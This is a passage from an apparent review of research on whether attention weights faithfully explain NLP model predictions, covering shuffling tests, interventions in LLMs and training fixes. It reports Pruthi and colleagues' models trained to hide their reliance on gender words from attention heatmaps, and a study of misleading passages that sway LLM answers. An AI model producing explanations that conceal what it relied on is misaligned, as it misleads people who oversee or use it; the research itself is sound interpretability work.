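Vashishth and colleagues checked the weights more directly by asking people to judge them. For each of two datasets, IMDB and bAbI, annotators saw 100 texts with the original weights and 100 with shuffled weights, in mixed order. They decided whether the three most heavily weighted words were relevant to the prediction, and they agreed closely (Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was above 0.8).

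| Dataset | Original weights: top words relevant | Original weights: prediction correct | Shuffled weights: top words relevant | Shuffled weights: prediction correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB | 84% | 91% | 12% | 84% |
| bAbI | 98.5% | 98% | 22% | 24% |

These judgements measure plausibility, which, as Bibal and colleagues note, doesn't ensure faithfulness. On bAbI, the model put its weight on words that people considered relevant and usually failed when shuffling moved that weight elsewhere, which is reasonable evidence for attention as an explanation on these artificial stories. On IMDB, the original weights also looked sensible, but shuffling them mostly left the predictions unchanged.

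Attention does not do better on text pairs by other measures. Vashishth and colleagues state that attention correlates with feature importance in these tasks, but their evidence is an erasure test like Serrano and Smith's. Removing the most-attended position changed the output much more than removing a random one in pair and translation tasks, and only slightly more on single texts. This shows that the top position has influence but does not test the order of the rest. Jain and Wallace compared rankings and found that BiLSTM attention agreed less with gradients on CNN and bAbI than on the sentiment datasets.

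Wen and colleagues found a similar pattern when they checked whether the hidden states with the most attention carried the most information about the output. Agreement between attention and information was lower on bAbI and SNLI than on single texts, especially with an encoder that processes each word separately. It also varied with the scoring function. Averaged over all datasets and encoders, their weighted version of tau was 0.80 for the function in Jain and Wallace's main models and 0.45 for a simplified version of the one in transformers.

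Wen and colleagues also froze the hidden states of the BiLSTM models and trained a new attention layer from scratch. The agreement stayed the same or rose slightly, which suggests that the attention layer learns to find informative hidden states. They acknowledge that this does not show which input words the information came from.

The failure to train adversaries for bAbI and SNLI supports treating attention as an explanation on text-pair tasks. The architecture may make such adversaries harder to train, since the second text's influence has to pass through the weights, but it doesn't rule them out. For the story "Sandra travelled to the garden.", a BiLSTM could copy the information about "garden" into the hidden state at the full stop, even without knowing the question. If the model then attended there, the heatmap would highlight punctuation.

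### From recurrent models to transformers

The difference between single texts and pairs largely disappears in transformers. Vashishth and colleagues fine-tuned BERT on single texts and text pairs, trained a standard transformer to translate, and shuffled the attention weights in more and more layers. Performance fell substantially in all three tasks. They argue that self-attention is not a gate, because each weight depends on two tokens even in a single text.

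This result is also expected because shuffling the weights in a BiLSTM classifier changes only the final average, whereas shuffling one layer in BERT changes the hidden states that the next layer reads, so the damage accumulates. In the translation model, the attention linking the decoder to the source sentence was among the most sensitive, and Vashishth and colleagues explain that disturbing it almost stops information from reaching the decoder. As on SNLI, a large drop in performance may show only that the model lost access to a text.

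Dong, Noci and colleagues (2025) avoided this problem in *Is Random Attention Sufficient for Sequence Modeling?* They trained small Llama-style transformers in which fixed random numbers replaced the attention weights. These numbers depend on position but not on the words, so information still flows between tokens, but the model can't adjust how it combines that information for a particular text. Unlike attention weights, the numbers can also be negative.

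The random model scored 92.6% on Yelp sentiment, slightly above the standard transformer's 90.6%, but only 11% on a retrieval task where the standard transformer scored 100%. The retrieval task lists between 1 and 30 pairs of symbols, with each number equally likely, then gives the first symbol of one pair and asks for the second. Guessing one of the listed answers would succeed about 13% of the time, so the random model had learned nothing useful about which pair to pick.

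So the tasks also differ in transformers, even when no text is hidden from the model. Retrieval needs attention weights that depend on the input, but sentiment classification hardly needs them. The random model was also clearly worse at predicting the next word in ordinary text, which is what large language models are trained to do.

In a third version, Dong and colleagues left the query and key matrices at their random starting values but let the attention weights vary with the input as usual. This model solved 97% of the retrieval problems. The rest of the network had adapted its vectors so that the untrained matrices produced useful attention patterns. Wiegreffe and Pinter's point that attention and the rest of a network fit each other therefore applies here too.

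### Does behaviour change when attention changes?

Recent studies of generative language models have changed attention directly and observed the output. In *Spotlight Your Instructions*, Venkateswaran and Contractor (2025) increased models' attention to instructions in a prompt. If the instructions receive less than 10% of a position's attention, the method multiplies their weights by the ratio of 10% to their current share, then rescales all the weights to sum to 1. For example, a share of 2% rises to $0.10/(0.10 + 0.98) = 9.3\%$.

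The tests covered seven models with 3 to 72 billion parameters and used 541 prompts with checkable instructions, such as a minimum number of words. The share of prompts for which a model followed every instruction rose by 5 to 11 percentage points in all seven. Setting the attention target too high made the output incoherent. *Instruction Following by Principled Boosting Attention of Large Language Models* (2025) reviews other methods that shift attention towards instructions for the same purpose.

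These results show that attention to instructions affects behaviour, but not that too little attention caused a model to ignore an instruction. Increasing attention may correct a failure that had another cause. Establishing that low attention was the cause requires comparing attention in failures and successes.

In *Semantic Gravity Wells*, Rana (2026) compared attention in failures and successes on prompts that forbid the most natural answer, such as a request for the capital of France without the word "Paris". The model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, broke the rule on 624 of 2,500 prompts. Among prompts with a strong pull towards the forbidden word, that word's mention in the instruction received 1.1% of the attention in failures and 1.2% in successes. The words "Do not" received 0.6% in both.

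The model attended more to the forbidden word, such as "Paris", than to "Do not" in 90% of the failures, but also in 93% of the successes. The revised version of Rana's paper therefore rejected the explanation that this attention pattern makes the prohibition work as a reminder. The first version had not measured how often its signs of failure also occurred in successes. Anyone who looks only at heatmaps of failures can make the same mistake.

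The clearest differences came from elsewhere in the network. When the model failed, the feed-forward part of the last layer, which processes each position separately, pushed harder towards the forbidden word. Rana also replaced the output of one attention layer at a time, at the answer position, with that layer's output from a run without the prohibition. This changed the forbidden word's probability by at most 0.10, whereas replacing the whole hidden state at that position changed it by up to 0.38.

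The study covers one model and one-word answers. It averages attention over heads, which could hide differences in a few of them. *Automated Attention Pattern Discovery at Scale in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that a classifier could distinguish correct from incorrect output by attention patterns, so such differences exist in other settings.

In *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention*, Dangal and Shakya (2026) tested whether shifting attention towards articles, prepositions and punctuation helps models use earlier context. They raised the attention scores of these tokens in four models with 124 million to 3.2 billion parameters and confirmed that the tokens received 16% to 24% more attention. GPT-2 and the smaller Llama model showed no significant improvement. OPT-1.3B improved at short distances and got slightly worse at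 long ones, for a net effect of about zero. The larger Llama model got worse, but that result comes from only two random seeds.

The paper concludes that average attention describes a model's computation but doesn't cause it, a stronger claim than its evidence supports. It confirms the shift in attention only for tokens five positions apart, although many of the null results concern longer distances. It also reports the effects in percentage points of "degradation", which it defines as the fall in attention with distance and doesn't redefine for this experiment. If the effects are measured that way, the experiment didn't test the models' predictions.

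Their other argument compares two models' memory for names. OPT-1.3B remembered names better than the smaller Llama model, and its attention also fell less with distance. This fits the hypothesis they reject, although they describe OPT's better memory as the opposite of what one would predict from attention.

### A stronger test on ten models

Nguyen and Salim (2026), in *Whether LLMs Can Navigate Beliefs and Facts Depends on How You Phrase It*, combined both kinds of evidence in ten models with 3 to 70 billion parameters. Their questions have the form "I believe that X. Do I believe that X?" The correct answer is always yes, but models often answer no when X is false, apparently because they check whether X is true instead of answering the question.

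If attention to the claim causes this error, models should attend to the claim more when they answer wrongly. All ten models did, and the difference was significant in nine, even after the researchers controlled for the claim's length. In Llama 3.1 8B, the claim received 2.2% of the attention before wrong answers and 1.6% before correct ones.

Nguyen and Salim then reduced the answer's attention to the claim in every layer. They used 50 questions to choose the size of the reduction and tested it on others. As a control, they also asked whether the claim was true, since a model that had simply become more inclined to say yes would do worse on that question.

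| Model | Accuracy on beliefs, before | After | Accuracy on facts, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 73.9% | 82.4% | 80.7% | 79.6% |
| Qwen 3.5 9B | 63.2% | 64.1% | 85.3% | 85.8% |
| Qwen 3.5 35B-A3B | 64.7% | 64.4% | 89.6% | 90.3% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 40.1% | 37.7% | 60.9% | 56.0% |

Only Llama 3.1 8B clearly improved. Some of the other models already answered nearly every question correctly, but Qwen 3.5 35B-A3B had plenty of room to improve. It also had the largest relative difference in attention between right and wrong answers, yet lowering its attention had no effect. So the same heatmap pattern accompanied errors in nine models but was shown to contribute to them in only one.

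The model may have used the claim even if the intervention fails. By the time it starts to answer, later words in the prompt have already attended to the claim, and their hidden states can pass the information on. *Ask Twice, Look Twice* (2026) describes this in a model that answers questions about images. Blocking all direct attention from the answer position to the question lowered accuracy only from 0.588 to 0.532, because other tokens relayed the question's content. A heatmap for the answer position doesn't show these indirect routes.

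### When a single link decides the answer

Cutting attention has a much larger effect when the model has no good alternative route. *Lost in the Prompt Order* (2026) reports that blocking attention from the answer options to the preceding context lowered accuracy by 26.8% on average. *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers* (2026) studied small transformers trained on bracket sequences and found a layer that put at least 98% of its attention on the one bracket that mattered. Cutting that link made accuracy collapse, while cutting a random link lowered it by only about 0.014, so in this case the heatmap does identify the position the model needs.

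Sun, Kong and colleagues (2026), in *How LLMs Are Persuaded*, found something similar in larger language models from the Llama 3, Qwen 3, OLMo 2 and Gemma 3 families. They gave the models four-option questions and added a misleading passage in favour of a wrong option. When the passage changed a model's answer, they restored the output of one component at a time to its value from a run without the passage.

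Most components made almost no difference, but a few attention heads in the middle layers restored much of the probability of the correct answer. In Llama 3, the effect was concentrated in a single head. These heads copy whichever option they attend to, so changing their attention can change the answer.

The attention weights of such a head faithfully show which option it passes on, but a reader already knows that from the answer. The weights don't show why the model prefers that option. Sun, Kong and colleagues traced the preference to earlier heads that attend mainly to keywords in the misleading passage.

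## Must an explanation be exclusive, faithful or merely plausible?

Both sides of the 2019 exchange came to accept that, on some tasks, a model can make nearly the same prediction with very different attention weights. They disagreed about what this implies, and more experiments could not have settled the disagreement because it depends on what an explanation is supposed to do.

### The argument from exclusivity

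Jain and Wallace spread their reasoning over several pages. As an argument with premises and a conclusion, it runs roughly like this:

1. If an attention heatmap explains a prediction, the heavily shaded words are responsible for that prediction.
2. For many texts, a very different heatmap goes with almost the same prediction.
3. That heatmap is then as good an explanation as the original.
4. Two very different heatmaps cannot both be right about which words are responsible.
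5. So neither heatmap explains the prediction.

Step 4 requires an explanation to be exclusive. Wiegreffe and Pinter rejected this requirement, and also objected that the trained model might never produce the second heatmap. In their view, attention provides "an explanation; not the explanation". The last layer could reach the same output from many sets of weights, but the model computes one particular set, and the existence of others doesn't make that set false or meaningless.

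Jain and Wallace had partly anticipated this reply. They noted that their adversarial search might find other good explanations, in which case attention would provide sufficient but not exhaustive reasons. They thought this might be acceptable in some settings and a problem in others, but they preferred a model that highlights every plausible explanation.

### A review with two sufficient phrases

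In the invented review "a complete waste of time with dreadful acting", either complaint alone would be enough for a negative verdict. Suppose each hidden state depends only on its own word, as with Jain and Wallace's averaging encoder. The position scores are −5 for "waste", −5 for "dreadful" and 0 for every other word. The model puts 0.8 of its attention on "waste", 0.1 on "dreadful" and 0.1 on the other words combined.

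| Review | Average score | Probability of "positive" |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | −4.5 | 0.01 |
| Without "dreadful" | −4.4 | 0.01 |
| Without "waste" | −2.5 | 0.08 |
| Without either word | 0 | 0.50 |

Swapping the weights of "waste" and "dreadful" makes the heatmap very different but leaves the average score at exactly −4.5, so the prediction is the same. The two heatmaps don't contradict each other, because "waste" contributes −4.0 of the −4.5 with the original weights, while "dreadful" would contribute that much with the swapped weights. The model computed only the original weights, so the original heatmap correctly shows which word contributed most. Exclusivity is therefore too strict a test of whether a heatmap describes what the model did.

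The same heatmap is a poor guide to what the verdict depends on. It would lead a reader to expect a very different verdict without "waste", but the predicted chance of a positive review would still be only 8%. Jain and Wallace's preference makes sense for someone who wants to know what the verdict depends on, and for that person both words should be dark.

This defence of attention works only if the alternative heatmap highlights something that would also justify the prediction. It doesn't cover Jain and Wallace's own example, in which the search moved attention from "waste" to "was".

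### How much Wiegreffe and Pinter conceded

Wiegreffe and Pinter thought the dispute depended on the definition of explanation. They cite the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin, who defines explainability as a plausible but not necessarily faithful reconstruction of a decision. They also cite Mark Riedl, who compares explanations to the stories people tell to justify their past actions. If an explanation only has to be a convincing story, it doesn't have to be exclusive, because one decision can have many convincing stories.

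Jain and Wallace wanted to know how responsible each word was for the prediction, and Wiegreffe and Pinter accepted that exclusivity is a "well-defined" requirement for that purpose. They wrote that if a model can produce very different sets of weights for the same prediction, analysing its attention doesn't reveal how it gets from inputs to outputs. They said the adversarial models they had trained should give pause to anyone who looks to attention for "one true, faithful interpretation".

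This concedes more than their title suggests. In *The elephant in the interpretability room*, Bastings and Filippova point out that the main 2019 papers all stated an interest in whether attention faithfully represents each word's responsibility for the model's prediction. The lenient definition therefore defends a use of attention that these papers were not testing. It is also too broad, because a program that shaded every word on a fixed list of insults would produce convincing heatmaps for bad reviews without consulting the model. Under this definition, evaluating attention means asking people whether they find it convincing, which Wiegreffe and Pinter left to future work.

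But the two-phrase review suggests they conceded slightly more than they needed to. A heatmap can faithfully record one computation even if other weights would have given the same result.

### Why faithfulness and plausibility need separate tests

Jacovi and Goldberg argued in 2020 that researchers were confusing faithfulness with plausibility, and that this was dangerous. They imagine a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend and an explanation that the judge takes to reflect the model's reasoning. A plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst outcome here, because the judge will act on it.

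Faithfulness and plausibility don't guarantee each other. *Towards Faithful Model Explanation in NLP* (Lyu, Apidianaki and Callison-Burch, 2024) illustrates this with two extremes. A complete copy of a model's parameters would be a perfectly faithful explanation that nobody could understand. If researchers asked people which words they would use to make the decision and presented those words as the model's explanation, the explanation would be perfectly plausible but have nothing to do with the model.

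Jacovi and Goldberg drew several rules from the distinction between faithfulness and plausibility. Researchers should state which of the two they are testing. They should not test faithfulness by asking people to rate explanations, because the raters don't know how the model reached its prediction, and if they did, they would not need the explanation. They should not score explanations against correct labels either, since an explanation has to account for the model's mistakes too. And they should test attention as strictly as any other method, even though earlier papers had called it inherently interpretable.

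The rule about correct labels counts against one of Wiegreffe and Pinter's tests, which scored attention weights by how well they helped a simpler model predict those labels. The rule about human ratings seems right for ordinary predictions. It is less compelling when researchers have designed a case so that they know what the model relied on, as in the later tests with planted false statements. A person can then check the explanation against what the researchers know.

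### What people's own highlights can establish

Several studies have compared attention with the words that people consider important. Sen and colleagues (2020) asked people to highlight the words that mattered for classifying a text. According to Bibal and colleagues, the annotators agreed about 70% of the time, and attention in bidirectional recurrent models matched their highlights fairly well, with the best match for words on which the annotators agreed. Jain and Wallace cite a similar finding by Pappas and Popescu-Belis (2016) that their model's attention correlated relatively strongly with human attention when people agreed on the explanation.

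Sood and colleagues (2020) measured human attention with eye tracking instead of highlights. Model and human attention were more similar on easier tasks. LSTM and convolutional models performed worse the more their attention differed from people's, but XLNet, a transformer, did not. So at least one kind of model can do well without attending to a text as people do.

These studies are good evidence about plausibility. They also suggest that recurrent models often attend to positions whose words are informative about the correct label, which fits the finding that a simpler model could use a BiLSTM's attention weights well. But the highlights show what people would use to classify a text, and the model may have used something else.

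The two-phrase review shows how comparing heatmaps with human highlights can mislead. Most people would probably highlight both "waste" and "dreadful", so a heatmap with weights of 0.8 and 0.1 would match them only partly, although it accurately describes the model's computation. The program with the fixed list of insults would match them perfectly. People who feel that one reason is enough might highlight only one word, and they might not all choose the same one. Annotators may therefore sometimes disagree because the text contains redundant evidence, and no single heatmap could match all of them. Highlights are also usually all-or-nothing, so they can't show whether attention ranks the important words correctly.

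When a model makes a mistake, such as rating a glowing review as negative, a faithful heatmap should often look strange to a person. Lyu and colleagues note that a strange heatmap could mean either that the model reasons differently from people or that the explanation is unfaithful. Comparing the heatmap with human highlights can't show which is true, and neither can physicians' ratings of heatmaps over clinical notes.

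Pruthi and colleagues showed that an attention heatmap can be plausible without being faithful. They trained models on gender-biased data, so that the predictions relied heavily on words such as "he" and "she", and added a penalty for attending to those words. The models still used the words, but the words no longer stood out in the heatmaps. Bibal and colleagues conclude that such heatmaps mislead users into believing the models are unbiased.

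### The assumptions behind the tests

If human judgement can't test faithfulness, researchers need other tests. Jacovi and Goldberg found that the existing tests depend on three assumptions. They endorsed none of them, and all three look doubtful.

One is the model assumption, seen earlier with the trained adversaries, that models with the same predictions must reason in the same way. Lyu and colleagues reject it by pointing to sorting algorithms, which return the same list for any given input but work in different ways, so it would be odd to demand the same explanation for all of them.

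The prediction assumption is that a single model makes similar decisions on similar inputs if and only if its reasoning is similar. Jacovi and Goldberg see this assumption behind Jain and Wallace's tests, which look for different explanations of the same decision. Redundant evidence is a problem here too. Suppose someone softens "a complete waste of time" to "a bit of a waste of time", and the model still predicts "negative" but now relies mainly on "dreadful" and moves most of its attention there. A faithful heatmap ought to change as well, but under the prediction assumption that change would count as evidence of unfaithfulness.

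The linearity assumption is that some parts of the input matter more than others and that their contributions are independent. Every heatmap relies on it, and so do erasure tests. In the two-phrase review, deleting "waste" raises the probability of "positive" by 0.06 if "dreadful" is present and by 0.49 if it is absent, and a heatmap can't show both effects with a single shade for "waste".

Two measures that Jacovi and Goldberg describe as generalisations of erasure address part of this problem. Comprehensiveness measures how much the output changes when the top-ranked words are removed, and sufficiency measures how well those words alone reproduce it. The original heatmap does well on sufficiency, because with only "waste" left the probability of "positive" is 0.007, almost the same as for the complete review. It does badly on comprehensiveness, because removing "waste" raises the probability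 only to 0.08. Researchers can therefore measure Jain and Wallace's distinction between sufficient and exhaustive reasons.

### Faithfulness as a matter of degree

Jacovi and Goldberg also objected that researchers mostly used these tests to find a counterexample and declare a method unfaithful. An explanation simplifies what a model does and so loses information, which means any method's explanations will differ from the model's reasoning on some inputs. Every method will therefore eventually fail a strict yes-or-no standard, so such a standard doesn't help anyone decide which one to use.

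They proposed grading faithfulness by degree instead. A researcher could grade a method separately for each model and task, since attention might be faithful enough for film reviews but not for question answering. A researcher could also grade it for groups of similar inputs, or even single inputs, so that a user could trust particular explanations from a method that sometimes fails. The diabetes classifier supports grading by groups of inputs, since its attention was hard to replace only for patients with the diagnosis.

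Grading faithfulness by input matters most where errors have serious consequences. A judge gains little from knowing that 90% of explanations are faithful without knowing which ones aren't. That figure might be good enough for a developer looking for common faults in a model.

Jacovi and Goldberg proposed grading faithfulness but provided no scale, leaving the formal definition as a challenge to the field. Lyu and colleagues still found no agreed definition in 2024. Researchers usually define faithfulness through whichever test they run, and the results are often incompatible. A grade from an erasure test therefore can't be compared directly with a grade from a trained adversary.

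### Is changing the attention weights a valid causal test?

Many people who read a heatmap take it as a claim about causes. *Why Attention is Not Explanation* (Grimsley, Mayfield and Bursten, 2020) examines that claim using the philosopher James Woodward's interventionist account, in which a causal explanation must show what would have happened if things had been different. To find out whether one variable affects another, researchers need a "surgical" intervention, which changes the first while holding the other relevant variables fixed.

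Grimsley and colleagues judged that Jain and Wallace, like Serrano and Smith, were attempting causal arguments of this kind, but that their interventions were not surgical. The attention layer comes at the end of a long computation, and many of the relevant variables lie in earlier layers. They concluded that researchers cannot intervene surgically on attention, so attention weights alone can never causally explain a model's behaviour.

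That conclusion seems too strong for the classifiers in these experiments. The hidden states influence both the attention weights and the output, and the researchers held the hidden states fixed while changing the weights. The weights could then affect the output only through the weighted sum. Detaching the weights from the layer that normally computes them is legitimate in a causal test, because an intervention has to override a variable's usual causes. The experiments therefore measure the causal effect of the whole set of weights on the output, given the hidden states.

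Two obstacles remain. The weights must sum to 1, so changing one weight means changing at least one other. These tests also don't measure the effect of a word, because changing a word in a BiLSTM changes the hidden states, the weights and the output together. In a transformer, changing one layer's attention also changes the layers after it, but researchers can measure the total effect, as they did in later experiments that cut single attention links.

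Grimsley and colleagues argue that if unfamiliar weights give the right prediction, they may reflect a real causal relationship that people don't expect, so a strange adversarial heatmap isn't necessarily wrong. They also warn that explanations that only look causal can waste people's effort. For example, someone might remove the word "waste" from the two-phrase review to get a better rating and find that the rating barely changed.

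They recommend that researchers also consider explanations that don't trace causes, such as mathematical ones. For example, the arithmetic behind the adversarial search explains why predictions are so stable when the weights change, but not why a particular review got a negative rating.

### Why not use a method built for the purpose?

Bastings and Filippova asked who needs these explanations and why. In most of the papers they discuss, the goal was to find out which input words mattered most for a prediction, and the implied user was a model developer. A developer needs faithfulness more than plausibility, because a model that needs fixing may not reason as people do. Bastings and Filippova saw no good argument for using attention for this goal and user. Attribution methods, which they call saliency methods, were designed for this purpose.

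Bastings and Filippova prefer attribution methods to attention mainly because most of these methods take account of the whole path from the input words to the output. Attention weights describe one step on that path, after the encoder has mixed the words. They also found it ironic that researchers judged attention by comparing it with gradients, since the researchers could have used the gradients instead. Convenience doesn't justify choosing attention, because computing gradients takes one line of code and one extra backward pass through the network. Bastings and Filippova also cite a 2019 experiment by Ding, Xu and Koehn in which saliency methods produced better word alignments than attention even in translation, where the practice of reading attention weights began.

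Bibal and colleagues offer two replies. The first is that models already learn attention to improve their performance, so it would be useful if the weights could also serve as explanations without extra tools. The second is that the debate has led researchers to develop better forms of attention. The first reply gives a reason to hope that attention is faithful but no evidence that it is, and avoiding extra tools saves little. The second may justify the research, but it doesn't help a developer choose a method today.

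A stronger reply is that attribution methods have problems of their own. They often disagree with one another, especially on transformers, so advice to use one doesn't settle which to choose. Bastings and Filippova endorsed no particular method, acknowledged that some are unreliable, and thought that a list of scores for separate words explains a complex model only in a very narrow sense. These are good reasons to test an attribution method before relying on it, but they don't make attention a better default, since it would have to pass the same tests.

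The best case for studying attention comes from questions that don't involve ranking the input words. Bastings and Filippova themselves called the role of attention a perfectly justified research topic. Clark and colleagues (2019) found heads in BERT that link verbs to their direct objects, nouns to their determiners, and expressions to earlier mentions of the same thing. Vig and Belinkov (2019) found that some groups of heads in GPT-2 attend to particular parts of speech. These results describe how a model tends to work across many texts, which a ranking of the words in one text could not show.

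Attention may also be useful to other users. Bastings and Filippova mention a 2019 study by Strout and colleagues in which people completed a task faster with heatmaps from attention trained on human highlights than with ordinary or random heatmaps. That speed helps someone who has to find the relevant passage in a document quickly, even if the model's output depended on something else.

Findings about attention heads still need a causal test before anyone uses them to explain a prediction. Lyu and colleagues cite experiments in which language models encoded the tense and number of words, though neither was relevant to the task. A head that reliably links verbs to their objects may likewise contribute nothing to a particular decision.

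## Can attention be made faithful by changing the model or its training?

Changing the model or its training can make predictions depend much more on the attention weights, usually with a loss of no more than two or three points of accuracy. It is much less clear that the weights then show which words the model relied on. Most of the evidence comes from small text classifiers like those of 2019, and a model can pass several of the tests even if its attention is not faithful.

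### Hidden states that point the same way

Mohankumar and colleagues blamed the hidden states for the fact that shuffled weights often leave a prediction unchanged. If all the hidden states in a text point in nearly the same direction, every weighted average of them does too, so the weights hardly matter. They measured this with conicity, the average cosine between each hidden state and the mean $\bar{h}$ of them all:

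$$\text{conicity} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \cos(h_t, \bar{h})$$

Conicity is 1 when all the hidden states point the same way. In ordinary left-to-right LSTM models it averaged between 0.43 and 0.77, depending on the dataset. Randomly oriented vectors would have had a conicity between 0.02 and 0.30.

They tried two remedies. The Orthogonal LSTM takes each new hidden state $\hat{h}_t$ and removes the part that lies along the sum $m_t$ of the earlier ones:

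$$h_t = \hat{h}_t - \frac{\hat{h}_t^\top m_t}{m_t^\top m_t}\, m_t$$

The Diversity LSTM keeps the usual encoder and adds a multiple of the conicity to the training loss.

Diversity training cut conicity by 71% to 93%. Accuracy fell by at most 2.5 points on single texts and by 4.9 points on the CNN questions. The Orthogonal LSTM's accuracy varied more, falling 8.8 points on CNN but rising 16 points on the bAbI questions that need two facts.

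With both remedies, shuffling the weights changed the output much more than before, and erasing hidden states in order of attention flipped decisions sooner. The Diversity LSTM also reduced the share of attention on punctuation from 29% to 3% on Yelp. Annotators preferred its heatmaps for 72% of the Yelp reviews and 99% of the simplest bAbI questions, although this is evidence of plausibility rather than faithfulness. SNLI was an exception to the general improvement: the correlation between attention and gradients fell from 0.58 to 0.51.

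Conicity is only an indirect measure of how much the position scores $\theta \cdot h_t$ differ, which determines how much the weights can affect the prediction. The hidden states $(10, 1)$ and $(10, -1)$ have a conicity of 0.995, but with $\theta = (0, 5)$ they score 5 and −5, so the prediction depends entirely on the weights. Conversely, 100 mutually orthogonal hidden states of equal length have a conicity of only 0.1, but a classifier could still give them all the same score, and then shuffling the weights wouldn't change the prediction. An LSTM could therefore satisfy the penalty by recording the effect of "dull" in a different direction at every position. The shuffling results suggest that this mostly didn't happen, but the method doesn't rule it out.

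### Keeping each hidden state close to its word

Tutek and Šnajder computed the probability that the classifier would output if all the attention were on one hidden state. For a sentence from SST, nearly every position, including those of neutral words, gave about the same probability as the whole sentence. They argued that this happens because training for classification doesn't require the encoder to preserve the individual words.

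Their main remedy, called tying, penalises the distance between each hidden state and the input vector $e_t$ of its own word:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{tying}} = \frac{\delta}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \lVert h_t - e_t \rVert^2$$

where $\delta$ sets the strength of the penalty. In another version, they hid 15% of the words and trained the encoder to predict them as well as the label, much as BERT's designers had done.

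The table compares ordinary BiLSTM models with tied ones. The last two columns give the average probability from a single hidden state when the model is right. A neutral word should give about 0.5, so lower is better.

| Dataset | F1, ordinary | F1, tied | Loss from shuffling, ordinary | Loss from shuffling, tied | Single state, ordinary | Single state, tied |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST | 0.842 | 0.835 | 0.050 | 0.180 | 0.71 | 0.59 |
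| AG News | 0.959 | 0.950 | 0.039 | 0.146 | 0.89 | 0.62 |
| 20 Newsgroups | 0.909 | 0.914 | 0.141 | 0.432 | 0.81 | 0.58 |
| IMDB | 0.883 | 0.871 | 0.134 | 0.433 | 0.63 | 0.53 |
| Anaemia | 0.924 | 0.913 | 0.224 | 0.276 | 0.57 | 0.53 |

Tying cost at most 0.012 in F1 and made every model more sensitive to its weights, though only slightly on Anaemia.

Tutek and Šnajder also tried two simpler versions, appending the word's input vector to its hidden state or adding the two together, but these mostly failed. The added version kept at least as much information about the word as tying did on most datasets. Yet only on 20 Newsgroups did shuffling hurt the appended version clearly more than the ordinary model, with a loss of 0.282 compared with 0.141. The two losses were close on the other four datasets, and Tutek and Šnajder report that the added version behaved similarly. Both versions leave information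 about neighbouring words in the hidden state. Tying probably works better because it penalises everything in the hidden state that differs from the word's own vector.

The benefit may not hold in deeper models. On IMDB, the loss from shuffling a tied model fell from 0.433 with one LSTM layer to 0.213 with three. Tutek and Šnajder called the multilayer results far from conclusive and described attention in their improved models as "by no means foolproof".

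### A fixed score for every word

Chrysostomou and Aletras (2021), in *Improving the Faithfulness of Attention-based Explanations with Task-specific Information for Text Classification*, accepted that hidden states mix words and added a term that doesn't. Their models multiply each attention weight by a learned score $s$ for the word at that position:

$$h_\alpha = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \alpha_t \, s_{x_t} h_t$$

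All three of the scoring methods compared give each vocabulary word a single number, so the score of "dull" is the same in every text. The simplest method learns one multiplier for each word and applies it to the sum of the entries in the word's input vector.

They tested five encoders on five datasets, including BERT with an extra attention layer on top. Unlike Serrano and Smith, they deleted words from the text, so the test concerns words and not hidden states. They ranked the words either by attention weight or by the weight times its gradient. The table shows the average share of words they had to delete before the decision flipped, using the simplest scores.

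| Encoder | By weight, ordinary | By weight, scaled | By weight × gradient, ordinary | By weight × gradient, scaled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 0.59 | 0.46 | 0.52 | 0.29 |
| BiLSTM | 0.56 | 0.48 | 0.44 | 0.20 |
| Convolutional | 0.45 | 0.47 | 0.27 | 0.16 |
| Each word separately | 0.41 | 0.43 | 0.17 | 0.15 |

F1 never fell by more than 0.02 with this version. But most of the improvement is in the ranking that uses gradients, and the raw weights gained much less. When Chrysostomou and Aletras deleted only the most-attended word, scaling lowered the rate of flips from 8.4% to 7.3% with the usual scoring function.

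For example, if two words have attention weights of 0.5 and 0.1 and learned scores of 0.1 and 3, their hidden states enter the sum with factors of 0.05 and 0.3. The second word has the larger factor, but a heatmap of the attention weights would highlight the first. The gradient with respect to a weight includes the learned score, so multiplying the weight by its gradient corrects the order. Anyone who uses this design therefore has to display something other than the attention weights.

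Scaling also usually made decisions flip sooner for integrated gradients and other methods that don't use attention. So part of the gain probably comes from models that depend on fewer words or whose decisions change more easily, regardless of which method ranks the words. Chrysostomou and Aletras report that attention times gradient beat three other methods in 40 of 50 comparisons, but they took the attention from scaled models and the other methods' scores from unscaled ones.

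### When the weights carry the answer

A model can depend heavily on its attention weights for a bad reason. Bai and colleagues showed this by adding the same four tokens, "A", "B", "C" and "D", to every IMDB review in their experiment. Their model computed the attention weights from the whole review but could attend only to the first five words and the four added tokens. Because the added tokens were the same in every review, they carried no information about the film.

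The model still used the letters, giving 68% of its attention to "A" alone on positive reviews and 93% to "B", "C" and "D" on negative ones. The part of the model after the attention layer could then predict the label from which letters had the weight. Bai and colleagues call this a combinatorial shortcut. They suggest that the model favored "A" on positive reviews because the letter's fixed input vector happened to lie slightly closer to "good" than to "bad".

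One remedy is to train the later part of the model with random attention weights, freeze it, and then train the attention layer. Random weights carry no information about the input, so the later part has to learn to use the words.

The other remedy reweights the training examples. An example with label $y$ and attention weights $m$ counts

$$w = \frac{P(y)}{P(y \mid m)}$$

times, where a second classifier estimates $P(y \mid m)$ from the attention weights alone. Suppose the two labels are equally common, but 90% of the reviews with most of their weight on "A" are positive. Each of those positive reviews then counts $0.5/0.9 = 0.56$ times and each negative one $0.5/0.1 = 5$ times. After this correction, weight on "A" no longer predicts the label.

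Random pretraining lowered the added tokens' share of attention to 7% on positive reviews and 21% on negative ones, and reweighting lowered both to about 7%. In a model with a more complex network after the attention layer, reweighting raised the share slightly on positive reviews, from 17% to 20.5%, and lowered it on negative ones from 85% to 20.8%. The two shares became nearly equal, which suggests that the model had stopped using these tokens as a signal. The experiment measured attention but not whether the remedies reduced accuracy.

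### Training attention to withstand disturbance

Kitada and Iyatomi (2020), in *Attention Meets Perturbations*, wanted nearly the opposite of what tying achieves. They took Jain and Wallace's results as a sign that attention is vulnerable to small disturbances and trained models to predict correctly in spite of them. At each training step, they add to the attention scores $e$ the disturbance of size $\epsilon$ that should increase the loss $\mathcal{L}$ most:

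$$r = \epsilon\, \frac{g}{\lVert g \rVert}, \qquad g = \nabla_{e}\, \mathcal{L}$$

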